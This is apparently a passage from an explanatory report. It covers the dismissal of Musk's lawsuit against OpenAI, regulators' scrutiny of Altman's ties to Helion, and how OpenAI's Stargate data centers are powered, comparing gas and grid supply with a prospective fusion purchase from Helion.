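The trial ended on May 18 without deciding anything about Helion. After less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and his lawyers used Helion mainly to argue that Altman had enriched himself and could not be trusted, which the verdict did not settle. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters he would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

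Two groups of politicians took up the conflict during the trial. On May 8, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was "artificially increasing the market value of other companies" in which their executives held stakes. He cited the proposed $500 million investment in Helion. The committee asked OpenAI for a briefing from its chief legal officer or a similar official by May 22, along with documents going back to 2015 on its audit committee and conflict-of-interest policies. It did not ask Altman to testify, as The Decoder had reported.

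Those documents could show what OpenAI's rules required of Altman and whether he followed them. The letter contains no new evidence about Helion because Comer took his account of the proposal from the Journal.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it goes public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest," according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They were particularly concerned about state pension funds, many of which hold pooled investments that would include OpenAI once its shares were trading. This would make the funds "forced buyers," a phrase Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*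 (2026) quoted from the letter. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose its executives' conflicts and transactions before trading began. The SEC declined to comment.

OpenAI confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork for a public offering on June 8, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments, but only the SEC's staff can examine it for now. US rules require a company to make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and to describe transactions above $120,000, including proposed ones, in which an executive has a material interest. A large power purchase from Helion would very likely qualify. Altman said in September that the offering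 had moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), so investors may have to wait until then for OpenAI's own account of its dealings with Helion.

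## How OpenAI powers its data centers, and where Helion would fit

Most of the electricity OpenAI expects to need is for Stargate, its program with partners to build very large AI data centers. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced it on January 21, 2025 as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The name has since become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). At a typical Stargate site, a developer constructs the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

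### Capacity contracted, under construction and running

OpenAI originally aimed to secure 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. On April 29, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed that target, having added more than 3 GW in 90 days. The 10 GW refers to signed contracts, not working data centers. Of the recent additions, 2 GW came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

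OpenAI has since announced about 8 GW in Ohio and 3.2 GW in Georgia. In November, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reported another 457 MW from a smaller cloud company. If the April total included none of these, OpenAI has now contracted for more than 21 GW. The sum is rough because some figures count only IT power, the electricity the computers use, while others include cooling and everything else on the site. In a hot place, the difference can be more than 40 percent.

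Much less is under construction. In April, the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and company filings to survey seven US sites (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). Five, with a planned total of 8.1 GW, were being built and had no capacity running. A sixth, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory and showed no large data center construction.

The seventh site, in Abilene, Texas, was the only one running. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI first estimated the site's capacity at 0.6 GW, then halved the estimate within days because an Oracle post implied that only two of the eight buildings were working. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started around November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. OpenAI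 also rents capacity elsewhere. Converge Digest put the total computing power available to OpenAI in 2025 at about 1.9 GW, and the company's worldwide target for 2030 at 30 GW.

### Power for three campuses

Abilene gets its electricity from the Texas grid and from gas turbines on the site. Crusoe, which built the campus, also bought and installed the turbines. They can produce 360 MW and took 13 months to build, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Crusoe says the grid connection lets the campus draw mainly on the region's renewable energy, and it has announced plans for solar panels and batteries at the campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*.

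Crusoe has given conflicting accounts of what the turbines are for. Its permit application listed them for "primary and backup power," according to Data Center Dynamics. It later told the newsroom Floodlight, in a story published by The Texas Tribune, that they would serve only as backup, although the permit allows them to run continuously. Each account may be true of a different period. In April, Epoch AI said the campus ran on a mix of gas and grid power. A 1 GW substation was still being finished then, and the older one could carry only 200 MW. The new substation looked complete by July. With both substations working, the grid could in principle supply the whole campus, while the turbines could supply at most 30 percent of the power it needs.

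Abilene may use more gas, as its developers have applied to add 41 turbines. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a planned expansion of 1,398 MW. It is uncertain how much of that power would serve OpenAI, because OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge the campus and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site.

A data center runs day and night, so its annual consumption is close to its power demand times the 8,760 hours in a year. At a constant 1.2 GW, Abilene would use 10.5 TWh a year. If the load averaged 80 percent of that, an assumption for illustration, it would use 8.4 TWh, or about 0.2 percent of US electricity consumption. Helion's Orion plant, running at its full 50 MW all year, would produce 0.44 TWh. Supplying Abilene at full load would take 24 such plants.

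The campus in Shackelford County, just across the county line, will generate all its electricity on site from gas. On November 19, 2026, Texas gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Epoch AI expects the site to draw about 2 GW, so the new permit leaves room for the spare engines that a campus without a grid connection needs when others are down for repair.

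The largest project is in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT capacity there for 20 years. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The first 800 MW, due in 2028, will rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment. The rest needs new power plants. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) said in March that SB Energy plans to build 10 GW of generation for the site and connect it to the grid, and that 9.2 GW of it will burn natural gas.

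### What OpenAI asks of the government and promises to its neighbors

OpenAI wants the United States to build power plants much faster. In policy proposals from September 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that AI's demand for energy could lead to new power generation and that modernizing the grid would lower costs for households. The following month it asked the White House to commit the country to building 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, and noted that in 2024 China had added 429 GW and the United States 51 GW. At the pace OpenAI requested, the country would add the equivalent of Helion's 50 GW every six months.

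Utilities often spread the cost of new plants and power lines over all their customers. In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Stargate Community* to pay its own way on energy so that its campuses would not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners are paying for new power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will mostly use plants it already has, and the project will pay for a new battery.

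In Georgia, the utility Georgia Power will supply a campus in Effingham County. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) said that families would not subsidize the project and that state rules prevent the utility from passing the project's costs on to them. The environmental group NRDC (2026) urged the staff of the state's utility regulator to make sure that the contract contained "enforceable protections" for other customers. A central protection is the minimum bill, which a customer owes even if it uses less electricity than planned. Without it, other customers could have to pay for power plants built for a data center that never grew to its full size.

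The regulator approved the contract in August. Georgia Power has not disclosed what kind of plants it will build, according to *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026). OpenAI agreed to cut its demand by up to 1 GW, almost a third of the total, when the grid needs it. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* extended the idea to its future campuses. Such cuts could reduce the number of plants a utility has to build for a few very hot or cold days each year, but they don't change where the electricity comes from the rest of the time.

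### Where Helion would fit

The 5 GW that Axios reported for 2030 would be half of Stargate's original target, or a sixth of the 30 GW OpenAI wants by that year. The 50 GW for 2035 is larger than any target OpenAI has published for its own capacity, and could power more than 40 campuses the size of the one in Abilene. OpenAI would need that much only if it kept growing quickly after 2030, or if it resold some of the power.

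Helion's first plant won't start before 2028, and Microsoft has already contracted to buy its output. By then OpenAI will need power at nearly all the sites it has announced. The table combines Epoch AI's survey with later announcements.

| Site | Planned power | When it is due | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running | Grid and on-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
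| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | New plants and storage built by SB Energy |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Grid, with new solar and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Grid, with a new battery |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 GW | 2028 to 2032 | Grid; type of new plants undisclosed |
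| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW (IT power) | 2028 to 2032 | Grid, with new plants, mostly gas |

Helion might have a second plant in time for only the later phases in Georgia and Ohio, and OpenAI has already arranged other power supplies for both sites. OpenAI's announcements for these sites do not mention Helion. Neither does *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief financial officer listed its chip, data center and energy providers in August 2026. Helion's electricity would therefore go to campuses that OpenAI has not yet announced, or replace gas at existing ones in the 2030s.

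The small size of Helion's machines would not be an obstacle, because data center developers are already willing to run a campus on hundreds of VoltaGrid engines that produce about 4 MW each. Forty of Helion's machines could power the Shackelford County campus if they worked as planned.

### Whether to buy unproven power early

An early agreement with Helion can be a sensible bet for OpenAI because it costs little, provided that OpenAI pays only for electricity it receives. It also gives OpenAI a place near the front of the line, which can be valuable because a working fusion plant would probably have a long waiting list. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for the large, efficient gas turbines that utilities prefer has grown to as long as seven years, which is why Crusoe bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines.

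The agreement may also make the plant more likely to be built, since Helion has already used it to try to attract investors who could pay for its factories.

The objection is that a promise of power for the 2030s doesn't change the power OpenAI uses now. SB Energy's planned gas plants in Ohio alone would have almost twice the capacity of Helion's 5 GW. They would also be hard to displace, because gas plants usually run for decades, and an owner who has already paid for one can sell electricity for little more than the cost of fuel and maintenance. Fusion power would have to compete with that price in 2035, rather than the higher price a new gas plant would need to charge. The prospect of clean power later can also make new gas plants seem temporary, even if nobody has set a date for closing them.

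Both views can be right, but the objection is stronger for this decade, since OpenAI and its partners have not reduced or delayed any known gas project because of Helion. The agreement would be valuable in the 2030s if Helion's machine works. It would become a real part of OpenAI's energy supply if a contract named a site and a delivery date, or if a developer planned a smaller gas plant because it expected fusion power.

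Google's June 2025 agreement to buy power from Commonwealth Fusion Systems already comes closer to that. It covers only 200 MW, but that is half the planned output of a specific plant, due in Virginia in the early 2030s.

Google is also a shareholder in Commonwealth. It first invested in 2021 and invested more when it signed the purchase agreement. Commonwealth can spend that money on its prototype, whereas a promise to buy electricity helps only if it persuades someone else to invest. Google will lose its investment if the technology fails, and will own part of a more valuable company if it succeeds. OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, so it has less to lose, but any rise in Helion's value goes to Altman and the other shareholders.

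Google is buying from a company that has not produced net electricity, and the purchase doesn't reduce Google's use of gas or grid power today. If the Virginia plant opens on time, Google's share would power about a sixth of a campus like Abilene.
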